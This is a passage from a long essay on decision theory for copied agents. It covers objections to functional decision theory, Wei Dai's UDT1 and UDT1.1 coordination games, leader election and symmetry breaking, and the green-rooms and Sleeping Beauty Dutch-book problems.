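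Schwarz also thinks FDT picks out too large a function. He imagines someone who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing. So FDT recommends having them. The agent has to imagine a different output for everyone who ever followed FDT, including his father, even though he is only deciding what to do himself.

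It is also odd to imagine that output, because a function's output is a mathematical fact and the agent has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the lack of a theory of such suppositions as a challenge separate from FDT's counterintuitive verdicts. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary possibility. That would avoid the impossible mathematics, but a copy would still have to decide whether the copy in the other room is the same kind of agent.

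### MacAskill's calculators

A more basic objection is that the physical facts may not settle which function a system computes. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also uses two calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign land. They are identical, except that the foreign one prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which is right, only two physical processes and ways of interpreting their outputs.

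If the algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret the process, then even a predictor who simulates the agent runs the agent's algorithm only under some interpretations, and functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one box or two depending on which we pick. MacAskill considers the reply that a good theory of physical computation would settle which algorithm a process runs. But most such theories rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are usually many mappings. If some process in the US economy happened to map onto the agent's algorithm, imagining a different output from the algorithm would mean imagining a different economy.

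A commenter on MacAskill's essay answered that the two algorithms only need to be isomorphic, meaning we can translate one into the other step by step. If the agent's choices are "one-box" and "two-box" and its simulation prints "une boîte" and "deux boîtes", we can pair each choice with an output and ask which pair is better. The problem determines which pairing to use. The agent and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences matter only if the payoffs depend on them.

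This is a good answer to the minus signs. In the twins' dilemma, the payoffs depend on which buttons the copies press, and renaming the buttons doesn't change who gets paid. But it doesn't help with the economy or the machine that always cooperates, because an isomorphism matches what two systems actually do, while FDT depends on what one would have done if the other had concluded differently.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this family, agreed in his reply to MacAskill that a successful account must not bring in the economy. He called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thought other theories also rely on things they don't explain. CDT, for example, takes its causal graph as given. And a robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might well find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation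 than that the two run on separate computers. Demski added that he needs facts about which computation is running anyway, to reason about self-location and about which systems can suffer. Thirding does count copies, so it needs a standard for what counts as a copy. But needing such facts for several purposes doesn't show that they exist.

He also suggested that the dependencies could be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, while granting that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. This would help with another of MacAskill's objections, in which a predictor is changed bit by bit until it is only a physical process that happens to correlate with the agent's choice. At some point FDT switches from one box to two, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Commenters replied that decisions often switch suddenly, as when a traveller changes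 hotels because one price has risen slightly above another.

The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. When one price just passes the other, the two hotels are about equally good, so the choice between them matters little. In the twins' dilemma, the advantage of cooperating is 3Δ − 2. If Δ falls gradually, this advantage passes smoothly through zero, and an agent near that point loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. But if running the same algorithm is all or nothing, and a copy that isn't running it chooses independently, then altering a single neuron takes the advantage from +1 to −2.

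The dispute revived in 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog raised the problem of near-copies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Applying FDT requires knowing whether Claude Opus 4.7 would have decided differently if Claude Opus 4.6 had. The probability of one choice given the other isn't enough to answer this, because FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlation.

He also describes a loop. Suppose someone who has been psychologically identical to me until now defects. If I defect too, we seem to run the same algorithm, so I should cooperate. But if I cooperate, we seem to run different algorithms, so I should defect. The loop arises because our final acts count as evidence of which algorithm each of us runs. If we fix the algorithm and its input before the choice, two agents who share that input and a deterministic algorithm can't choose differently. The loop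 remains a problem for anyone who judges whether two agents match by what they end up doing.

Defenders responded within weeks, but mostly without supplying the missing theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that FDT may be underdefined and sketches a variant meant to avoid the problems MacAskill and Schwarz raised. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT's verdicts and leaves the question of impossible suppositions to people who know that research better. *Decision theory and metaphysics* (2026) argues that FDT's practical recommendations follow from an ordinary framework of commitments, and that only the full theory needs the controversial metaphysics. The sequence goes on to argue that this metaphysics is true.

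### How can people judge without their source code?

Even if there is a fact about whether two agents run the same procedure, an agent still has to find it out. Dai raised this problem for his own theory, UDT, in a list of open questions titled *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. UDT assumes that an agent has its source code, S, and its inputs, X, as strings of symbols. The agent can then treat the link between its choice and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical problem. For instance, it might try to prove that if S returns "cooperate" on X, then another program does too. Humans have neither string, and Dai asks how they should reason about such correlations.

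Having the code wouldn't always settle whether two copies run the same decision procedure. No general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. The boundary problem also remains, because a programmer chose where to separate the program from its input.

A researcher in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that works with sets of probability distributions, offered Dai three possible answers. People might have something like unconscious access to their source code, since they seem to have an intuitive idea of which minds count as "me". The theory might allow an agent to be uncertain about its own code. Or we might model humans as agents whose reasoning doesn't require access to their code. Dai thought the work was too early to change his view that most problems on his list are wide open. The appeal to intuition seems the weakest of the three,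 because someone's sense of who resembles them could easily be based on shared memories or values, and the previous section showed that neither is necessary for making the same choice.

*Notes on can you control the past* argues that only the agent's algorithm for one simple problem has to match, which would make the task smaller. But small parts of two minds can overlap without being the same. The post describes one calculator checking whether 7 divides 1331 and another checking whether 1331 is prime. If the second tries each possible divisor in turn, it may answer the first calculator's question along the way. Two people thinking about a dilemma could share one step of an argument and disagree about the next, and they may not be able to tell by introspection where the overlap stops.

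### Doing without sameness

The alternative is to ask only how strongly each copy believes that the other's choice depends on its own, not whether the two run the same algorithm. For EDT, that is Δ. More elaborate models use a dependence function, which describes how the other copies' choices vary with one's own.

Δ doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary. In the example with the stranger, A needs the probability that B cooperates given that A does, and given that A doesn't. Those probabilities are about two acts, so they stay the same whether we describe A and B as running f on two inputs or as running f_helped and f_cheated on one input. Likewise, someone who knows how both calculators behave can predict one display from the other without deciding what the minus signs mean. Near-copies get intermediate values of Δ, so we don't have to say exactly where one algorithm becomes another.

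Bentham's Bulldog considers this solution for FDT and objects that it turns the theory into an updateless form of EDT, which again recommends against smoking in the smoking lesion case. Restricting the beliefs to what other *algorithms* return doesn't help, he argues, because we can imagine an algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes them more likely to smoke. This is a serious problem for someone who adopted FDT to avoid EDT's verdicts. It is less of a problem for an EDT agent, who already counts correlations of every kind and can appeal to the tickle defence in the lesion case.

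Another of his arguments favours dropping sameness. Suppose one predictor reads a gene and another runs a simulation, and their forecasts always agree, even when they are wrong. FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene-reader and one box against the simulator. He thinks the method shouldn't matter if the forecasts always agree. A defender of FDT can reply that the forecasts agree about the choices people actually make, but if this agent had chosen otherwise, the simulation would have come out differently while the gene stayed the same.

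An agent that uses Δ needs more than a record of how often earlier copies matched. Suppose that in 905 of every 1,000 earlier pairs both copies made the same choice, with cooperation and defection equally common. One explanation is that each pair shared a leaning, which each copy independently followed 95% of the time. Another is that 81% of the pairs carried out a single shared calculation and the copies in the rest chose independently at random. Both predict this record, and both give Δ = 0.81 for a copy that knows nothing about itself. Now suppose a copy notices that it leans towards cooperating. If the pairs share only a leaning, Δ drops to zero, as before. If they share a calculation and the leaning is just the copy's forecast of the result, Δ is still 0.81 and EDT still recommends cooperating.

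More detailed records could distinguish the two explanations. When a copy acted against its leaning, its partner made the same choice 5% of the time if the two shared only a leaning, but 90.5% of the time if the leaning was only a forecast. So part of the original question is an ordinary one about how the copies produce their choices, which experiments could answer without a general theory of when two algorithms are the same.

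Nobody has such records for copied people, though, and no record will match an agent's situation in every detail. The agent has to decide which earlier cases resemble its own, which requires some view of what it has in common with its copies. Reading its own code would not reliably solve this problem, because an agent that worked out what it was going to do would give the other act a probability of zero. The probability of the copy's choice given that act would then normally be undefined, so an agent using Δ has to remain at least slightly uncertain about its own choice.

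Two agents with the same evidence could therefore reach estimates on opposite sides of the threshold for cooperating. EDT determines what each should do given its estimate, but not which estimate is better.

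## How can copies choose differently when the best plan requires it?

In the twins' dilemma, the copies do well by making the same choice. Wei Dai devised a game where they do well only by choosing differently. A machine copies an agent, and each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose the same option, neither gets anything. Every outcome pays both copies the same amount, so they only have to coordinate.

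Exact copies that follow a deterministic procedure S, however clever, always fail because S returns the same answer to both for the same input x. They both choose A or both choose B, and get $0 either way.

Randomness helps if each copy has its own independent source of it. If each chooses A with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1/2, so each copy should flip a fair coin, which gives each an expected $5. If the copies instead get their "random" numbers from a program that starts from their shared memories, they will draw the same numbers and make the same choice.

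Copies that are allowed to talk can do better. A commenter on *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a blog post about players who reason alike, proposed that each copy flip a coin n times and send the results to the other as an n-bit number. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller one takes A and the other takes B. If they are equal, each copy flips one more coin and lets it decide. The numbers are equal with probability 2^−n, and the final coins then match half the time, so the copies choose differently with probability

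1 − 2^−(n+1).

With one bit each, this is 3/4, and each copy expects $7.50. With ten bits each, it is 2047/2048, and each copy expects about half a cent less than $10.

All of this improvement depends on the coins. According to the post, an exact copy without them gains nothing from a communication channel, because it can work out what it would send and knows it will receive the same message.

### Electing a leader

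Computer scientists call this problem *symmetry breaking*. The standard version is *leader election*, where exactly one of several identical computers must declare itself the leader and the rest must declare that they are not. With two computers, this is Dai's game, where A means "leader" and B means "not the leader".

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic computers can't elect a leader in a symmetric network. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a short proof. Suppose the computers form a ring, start in the same state and run the same program in synchronized rounds. If they are all in the same state at the start of a round, they send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages and move to the same next state. They therefore remain in identical states after every round, and if one declares itself the leader, the others do so at the same moment.

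The simplest way round this result is to give every computer a different identity number and make the one with the smallest number the leader. Other kinds of indexical information can also work. In a row of three computers, the middle one can lead because only it has two neighbours. Miller, Pelc and Yadav (2020), in *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks*, studied which patterns of waking times allow otherwise identical computers to elect a leader. Two copies in Dai's game could use a similar method if one woke an hour before the other. A copy that found no message on waking would send one and take A, and a copy that found a message would take B.

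Independent randomness also breaks symmetry, but some computers may share a random source while others don't. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, worked out exactly how much sharing still lets a group elect a leader. If the computers all write on a common blackboard, they can eventually elect one only if at least one computer has a source to itself. Any two that share a source stay in the same state forever, so neither can become the only leader.

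Private channels between the computers make the condition weaker. The group can always elect a leader eventually, however its channels are numbered, if and only if the numbers of computers using each source have no common divisor greater than 1. For example, if two computers share one source and three share another, each computer in the smaller group can pair with one in the larger, and the computer without a partner becomes the leader. If two computers share each source, every computer has a partner, so none is left to lead. In a game with only two copies, each copy needs its own source.

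Devices sometimes share randomness by accident. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random keys for secure remote login.

Even with independent coin flips, the computers can't guarantee success by a fixed deadline. If a randomised method always worked within a hundred rounds, it would work even when every computer happened to get the same flips. Writing those flips into the program in advance would then give a deterministic method, which Angluin's result rules out. So the copies can make the failure probability of 2^−(n+1) as small as they like, but not zero.

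The copies must also be able to read each other's messages. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) concerns networks where a computer can tell that a message has arrived but can't rely on its content. If such a network is symmetric about one of its connections, no randomised method that is sure to finish can elect a leader with probability above 1/2. The smallest such network is two copies joined by a single wire. If they could exchange only blank messages with unpredictable delays, they would therefore still expect $5, the same as if they tossed coins without communicating.

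### Numbering the copies

In the full version of Dai's game, someone tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy knows the other's number. They could then win every time, for instance if copy 1 took A and copy 2 took B.

Dai found that his own theory, UDT1, might miss this solution. An agent using UDT1 looks for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent that did this for each input would reach the best overall policy, because it would account for the logical links between its copies. The numbered game seemed to be a counterexample.

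In his argument, copy 1 has received the input "1" and must compare S(1) = A with S(1) = B, so it needs to know what each would imply about S(2).

Suppose first that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Copy 1 then expects $0 whatever it does, which can't be right, since some policies win.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Copy 1 is certain of getting $10 from either option, so it has no reason to prefer one and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way with the input "2", finds the same tie, and also takes A, so both copies get nothing.

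A weaker correlation between the copies doesn't help either. Suppose copy 1 thinks that the other copy will match it with probability m, whichever option it takes. Then A and B are both worth 10(1 − m) dollars, so m affects how much copy 1 expects to win but gives it no reason to prefer either option. If both copies instead think that the other is more likely to take A, then B looks better to both, and they match again. This is Angluin's result in another form. Even though the copies have different inputs, they choose the same option if they reason about those inputs in exactly the same way.

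Dai's solution, UDT1.1, sets the input aside and compares whole policies. There are four.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A for 1, B for 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B for 1, A for 2 | B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so UDT1.1 picks the one that comes first in its list, "A for 1, B for 2". It looks at its input only after picking a policy. Both copies go through the same list, so they pick the same policy. Copy 1 then looks up 1 and returns A, while copy 2 looks up 2 and returns B.

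With U for the total value of what happens and X for the input, the two rules are:

UDT1: return the act y that maximises E[U | S(X) = y].

UDT1.1: find the policy s that maximises E[U | S = s], then return s(X).

UDT1 and UDT1.1 both use the agent's prior beliefs. UDT1 requires guessing what S returns on other inputs, while UDT1.1 doesn't, because each policy it evaluates specifies an output for every input.

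If someone had numbered the twenty players in Hofstadter's trillionaire example, they could have won the billion for certain by following the rule "send a telegram only if you are number 1" instead of rolling dice. Each player would have had a 5% chance of the prize before learning their number.

Comparing policies takes more work than comparing acts. Twenty numbers and two acts allow 2^20 deterministic policies, more than a million, while UDT1 would have only two acts to compare. An agent with rich sensory inputs couldn't evaluate every policy one at a time.

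### Two more games

Dai's game has two best policies, but UDT1 can also go wrong when there is only one.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin, shows the result to an agent, and asks whether the agent would like $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have answered if the coin had landed the other way. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. The best policy is to ask for $20 whatever the coin shows, and UDT1.1 always does this.

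An agent that follows UDT1 may miss the best plan. Suppose it sees heads and thinks that it would have asked for $10 on tails with probability t, independently of what it asks for now. Asking for $10 is worth 10t, and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − t), so the agent asks for $10 if t is above 2/3. It would reason the same way on tails, so its pessimistic prediction about itself turns out to be correct, and it gets half of what it could have had. Economists who study teams call a stable but worse arrangement like this an inferior equilibrium.

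Here, unlike in Dai's game, a strong enough link between the answers solves the problem. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to S ignoring the coin, and is sure that it would otherwise ask for $10 on tails. Asking for $10 is worth $10, and asking for $20 is worth $20q, so the agent asks for $20 if q is above 1/2.

In another game, two copies sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each copy which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each gets $500. If only one obeys, each gets $100. If neither obeys, they get nothing.

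Whether UDT1 can solve this depends on how we formalise it. One version acts only on what it can prove. When told to press button 1, it looks for a theorem of the form "if every copy told to press button 1 does so, the payoff is X". It can't find one, because the payoff also depends on a copy that may have been told to press button 2. UDT1.1 looks for theorems about whole policies, and "if every copy obeys its instruction, each gets $500" is easy to prove.

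A version of UDT1 that uses probabilities has much less trouble. Obeying always brings at least $100, which is the most that disobeying can bring, so obeying looks better under almost any beliefs about the other copy. The only exception is an agent that is certain the other copy will do the opposite of whatever the agent does, and that agent is indifferent. The button game is therefore a weaker argument for UDT1.1 than it first appears, because it shows a gap between acts and policies only for an agent that needs proofs.

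The gap comes from the copies' different inputs, and having several stable outcomes isn't enough to produce it. Suppose both copies get $100 if they both press button 1, $200 if they both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Nobody gives them any instructions, so they have the same input. There are two stable outcomes, but even the proof-based UDT1 can show that the copies will press the same button, so it presses button 2.

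UDT1 can also succeed if Dai's game is changed slightly. Suppose the copies get $10 each if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, but only $8 each if they do the reverse. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to take either option, copy 1 expects $5 from A and $4 from B, so it takes A. Copy 2 expects $5 from B and $4 from A, so it takes B, and they get $10 each. In Dai's original game the payoffs are symmetrical, so only a UDT1 agent's beliefs can give each copy a reason to prefer one option.

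### Did Dai assume too much symmetry?

Several of Dai's readers thought he had made the game look harder than it is. One said that, as copy 1, he would notice that pairing 1 with A and 2 with B had come to mind unprompted, infer that it would probably come to his double's mind too, and choose A. Dai answered that he had already given the solution. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could find it only by considering how its own output was linked to the other copy's, and whether the same algorithm would work on other problems.

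The reader's method works, and it doesn't require much confidence in the natural pairing, "A for 1, B for 2". Suppose each copy gives that policy 40% credence and each of the other three 20%. If copy 1 takes A, only the natural pairing and "always A" remain possible, so the other copy takes B with probability 2/3 and A is worth $6.67. If copy 1 takes B, the two remaining policies are equally likely, so B is worth $5. Copy 1 therefore takes A. By the same calculation, copy 2 takes B, and they win for certain. The method works for any credence above 25% in the natural pairing if the other policies share the rest equally.

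UDT1 can succeed if both copies start with the same slight leaning towards a successful policy, but something has to supply that leaning. English speakers get it from the order of the alphabet. Another reader asked what would happen if the options were called "blegg" and "rube" and the copies might hear them in different orders. The copies could sort the names alphabetically and give the first name to the copy with the lower number, but that rule for matching inputs to acts is already a policy.

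A more direct objection is that the appeal to symmetry is a mistake, because being told "1" and being told "2" are different situations. Even if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, S(1) = B need not imply S(2) = A, since copy 2 might take B either way.

UDT1 relies on what Dai called the agent's *mathematical intuition*, which gives the probability of each possible course of events if the algorithm returns a particular output on a particular input. Dai hadn't specified how it works, and Tyrrell McAllister, another of his readers, used this gap to build a UDT1 agent that wins. McAllister made copy 1 certain that copy 2 would return B whatever copy 1 did, and made copy 2 certain that copy 1 would return A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it returns A. Copy 2 returns B for a similar reason.

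Another commenter called this cheating because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then given them beliefs that made them do it. We could equally well make each copy certain that the other will return A, and then both would return B and get nothing.

McAllister replied by setting out three conditions that don't mention winning. The agent must be certain what would follow from each output it could give. It must receive the payoff it expects. And if we intervened to change only that one output, events must turn out as the agent would have predicted. He then went through every belief that copy 1 could have, assuming that copy 2 must meet the same conditions.

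| What copy 1 expects copy 2 to do | What copy 1 does | Does the belief meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Take B regardless | takes A | Yes, and both get $10 |
| Take A regardless | takes B | Yes, and both get $10 |
| Take the opposite of copy 1 | either | No: copy 2's act would not change if copy 1's did |
| Take the same as copy 1 | either | No: copy 1 expects $0 but gets $10 |

In the last two cases, copy 1 breaks a tie, and copy 2 correctly predicts its choice and takes the other option. Only the first two beliefs survive, and both lead to a win.

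This answers the charge of cheating in Dai's game, but the third condition causes problems in other games. It changes one output while holding the other fixed, as CDT does when it considers alternatives, so McAllister's conditions only require each copy to respond well to what the other actually does. In Dai's game, any stable outcome is also a best outcome. In the coin game, an agent that is certain it would have asked for $10 on the other side of the coin meets all three conditions while asking for $10. It gets the $10 it expected and correctly believes that asking for $20 would have got it nothing. McAllister suspected that his third condition would fail in some other game.

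His critic also thought he had misunderstood what mathematical intuition is for. In the critic's view, it should be one general method for estimating consequences, and we shouldn't choose its results separately for each game. When nothing in the problem settles what the other copy will do, the method should leave the agent uncertain. The critic allowed that it might still shift the probabilities slightly one way, perhaps by enough to decide the game. The example with 40% credence shows that a small shift can be enough, but nobody in the discussion had a general method that would produce it.

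UDT1.1 avoids this difficulty in Dai's game because it doesn't need to estimate how S(1) and S(2) are linked. It assumes that both copies will carry out whichever policy it selects, which is safe when they run the same code on the same list of policies.

### Breaking ties without shared code

UDT1.1 still has to break a tie between the two winning policies. Either policy gives the two copies different acts, so they succeed as long as they break the tie in the same way. UDT1 failed because its copies chose between acts instead of policies, so breaking the tie in the same way led both to choose A.

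Agents with different code may pick different policies. If agent 1 picks "A for 1, B for 2" and agent 2 picks "B for 1, A for 2", both take A. If each agent is equally likely to pick either winning policy, and they pick independently, they succeed half the time. Their expected payoff is then $5, the same as if they had no numbers and each flipped a coin.

The numbers 1 and 2 have an obvious order. McAllister asked what would happen if the labels were ♠ and ♣ instead. Two agents with different code might represent these symbols differently and have no reason to sort them the same way. One reader suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs before spades, while another thought spades conventionally came first. A search for the four suits listed from spades to clubs returned 4,090 results, and a search for the reverse order returned 2,950. If each agent picked an order at random in those proportions,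 and they agreed about everything else, they would pick the same order about 51% of the time and expect $5.13 each. They would do better if both knew the search results and chose the more common order, but they would need to agree to consult them.

Researchers who train artificial agents to cooperate have run into the same difficulty. *Self-play* trains the players of a cooperative game together, so they can settle on any convention that works. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that agents from separate training runs may have settled on different conventions, and may then do worse with each other than with their training partners. It proposes *other-play*, which trains each agent to do well with a partner whose policy has been randomly relabelled in ways that leave the game unchanged. This discourages the agent from relying on arbitrary conventions.

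No policy wins reliably in Dai's game under other-play. Swapping the names A and B leaves the game unchanged but turns each winning policy into the other. An agent following "A for 1, B for 2" would average $5, because its partner would follow the same policy half the time and the opposite policy half the time. Other-play can help agents avoid arbitrary conventions when a game offers something better, but every winning plan in this game is arbitrary.

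*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that giving every training program the same random seed isn't enough to make them break ties identically if the people who run them haven't agreed on labels for the problem. If one person lists A first and another lists B first, programs that always prefer the first option will prefer different options. The paper proposes ranking policies with a *tie-breaking function* that gives the same result however the problem is labelled. This helps when the tied policies differ in more than their labels. If A and B are interchangeable, it can't separate Dai's two winning policies, because a function that ignores the labels has to rank them equally. UDT1.1 can choose between the two policies because it uses the labels.

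Dai also considered a harder version where the two agents want different things. If both choose C or both choose D, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the agent that chooses D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Both agents want to choose differently, but each wants to be the one that chooses D. Dai could see no principled way to decide between the two good outcomes. He reasoned from his original game that if considering logical links isn't always enough to coordinate copies that share every goal, it may well not be enough to produce a fair outcome between agents with different goals.

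### When do two copies do "the same thing"?

So far we have assumed that we know when two copies choose the same option. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* argues that this assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose an agent and its exact copy each choose heads or tails, and each gets a point if they match. A superrational agent expects its copy to match it, so it can pick heads for any reason and be sure of winning. If they get a point only when they differ, the same agent expects to win at most half the time, and only if the two can flip independent coins.

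Yet these are the same game with different names. If we swap the words "heads" and "tails" for the second player only, the pairs of acts that counted as matching in the matching game now count as mismatching, and the payoffs stay the same. Classical game theory treats such a renaming as irrelevant, but for superrational players it turns a certain win into a certain loss, or an even chance at best.

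Physical details can settle what counts as the same act. Exact copies in matching rooms will both press the left button or both press the right one. If the hidden wiring is reversed in one room, pressing the same button registers as two different choices, and the copies win the mismatching game while acting identically. If someone labels the buttons "heads" and "tails" and swaps the labels in one room, the copies see different things and are no longer exact copies. So "the same act" means the same response as the copies' own procedure produces it, before the rules of the game label it. A related question in functional decision theory is whether two calculators that use different notation give the same answer.

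One commenter replied that renaming one player's acts doesn't preserve everything that matters, so the games were never equivalent. The author answered that this explains nothing, because if the right choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on sunspots, we could just as easily say that games played under different sunspots weren't equivalent. The commenter who knew distributed computing had a better reason for treating the games differently. In his field, getting identical machines to agree and getting them to differ are separate problems, and some systems can solve one but not the other.

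Another commenter suggested letting the players see their numbers. Player 1 can then take option 1 and player 2 can take option 2. The table shows how this changes the two games.

| Policy | Points each if matching wins | Points each if differing wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 0 |
| Always tails | 1 | 0 |
| Heads for 1, tails for 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails for 1, heads for 2 | 0 | 1 |

Exact copies without numbers can follow only the first two policies, which always win one game and always lose the other. Numbered copies can follow all four. A UDT1.1 agent wins both games, and renaming one player's acts changes only which rows of the table contain the wins. Numbering the copies therefore makes the two games equivalent again, as they are in classical game theory.

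The same commenter thought that a *correlated equilibrium* often describes such situations better than the usual solutions of game theory do. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal recommends an act to each player, and no player gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. For example, a traffic light can let each of two drivers go first half the time without a collision. The author was suspicious of this solution because it assumes that the players already agree on what the signals mean. A lamp that shows green in one room and red in the other helps the copies in Dai's game only if they already share a policy of choosing A on green and B on red.

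The commenter pointed out that learning agents can sometimes do without a lamp, because they can use the history of their earlier games as the signal. This works once the history looks different to each agent, but exact copies that have always made the same choices see the same history.

The author also noticed that numbering the players has a drawback, because numbered twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma needn't act alike either. UDT1.1 agents that value both copies' payoffs still pick "always cooperate", but EDT agents may not cooperate if the numbers lower Δ too far.

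## What goes wrong when copies update on what they see but still count each other's choices?

When what a copy sees tells it something about the world, it seems sensible for the copy to update its beliefs. It also seems sensible for it to treat its own choice as evidence about what the other copies choose. But copies that do both sometimes accept a plan they would all have rejected before seeing anything.

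### Green rooms and red rooms

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a dilemma where this happens. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and makes 20 copies of an agent that cares equally about all its copies. After heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. After tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if they all say yes.

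| Coin | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 copies gain $1 | 2 copies lose $3 | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 copies gain $1 | 18 copies lose $3 | −$52 |

Before any copy wakes, the policy of saying yes in green rooms is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20, so the agent wants its copies to refuse. A copy that wakes in a green room becomes 90% confident of heads, because nine times as many copies see green after heads as after tails. It also expects the other copies in green rooms to answer as it does, so it treats the deal as depending on its own answer. Saying yes now looks worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60, so all the copies in green rooms agree to the deal.

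The 90% isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose the experimenter picked one of the twenty copies at random and let it decide alone, with no deal if that copy was in a red room. A chosen copy that saw green would be right to say yes. Before the coin flip, that policy would have an expected value of +$2.80, because a green copy would decide in 90% of heads cases and only 10% of tails cases.

In the original dilemma, some copies see green however the coin lands, so a policy of saying yes takes effect as often after tails as after heads. But after heads, 18 copies each credit their own answer with the whole $12 gain, while after tails only 2 copies each blame theirs for the whole $52 loss. Averaging these twenty figures gives (18 × 12 − 2 × 52) / 20 = 5.60, a gain of $5.60. Each copy has already used the number of green copies to raise its confidence in heads, so it counts those copies twice if it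 also claims the total effect of all their answers.

The problem arises even if the copies don't care about each other. Yudkowsky also considered agents that only want paperclips, where a yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. The expected value of saying yes is −1 paperclip before the agents see their rooms and +0.6 after they see green. Agents could also learn this mistake by trial and error. If every copy in a green room is rewarded according to the total result, 18 copies learn from a gain of 1 after heads, but only 2 learn from a loss of 3 after tails. Over one heads round and one tails round, the rewards for saying yes add up to 18 − 6 = +12, although the agents have lost two paperclips.

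The problem doesn't depend on copying. Twenty strangers raising money for the same charity could each draw a marble from an urn that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red. If those who draw green vote on the deal and expect to vote alike, their calculation is the same as the copies'.

### A sure loss in white and black rooms

A halfer can avoid the loss in the green rooms by staying at 50% and refusing the deal, since somebody sees green whichever way the coin lands. However, halfers who think of themselves as a random one of all twenty copies still reach 90%. Conitzer designed his Dutch book so that switching between halfing and thirding wouldn't help.

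In his case, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. Two fair coins decide the colours of her rooms. The first makes Monday's room white or black. If the second lands "grey", Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands "opposite", Tuesday's room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one.

A bookie offers her two bets. She is offered Bet 1 once, on Sunday. It costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey, so she gains 22 or loses 20. She is offered Bet 2 every time she wakes in a white or black room, but not in a grey one. It costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands opposite, so each time she gains 9 or loses 24.

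| Coins | Monday | Tuesday | Bet 1 | Bet 2, Monday | Bet 2, Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | white | grey | +22 | −24 | no bet | −2 |
| White, opposite | white | black | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, opposite | black | white | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | black | grey | +22 | −24 | no bet | −2 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4. If Beauty accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

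Bet 1 has an expected value of ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = +1, and both CDT and EDT accept it. The trouble comes from bet 2. Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out the last row. She wakes in a white room exactly once in each of the other three, so halfers and thirders both give each row a probability of 1/3. She is now 2/3 confident that the second coin landed opposite.

If she follows CDT, she counts only the bet in front of her. It is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, and she refuses it. If she follows EDT and thinks she would make the same choice in a black room, she expects to win 9 twice if the coin landed opposite. Accepting is then worth

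(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4.

So she accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in black rooms too. But the expected value of always accepting bet 2, calculated beforehand, is ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3.

She doesn't need to be certain that the two choices match. Let r be the probability that she accepts in a black room given that she accepts in a white one, and s the probability that she accepts there given that she refuses in the white one. Accepting is worth (2/3)(9 + 9r) − 8, and refusing is worth (2/3)(9s). Since Δ = r − s, accepting is better by

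6Δ − 2.

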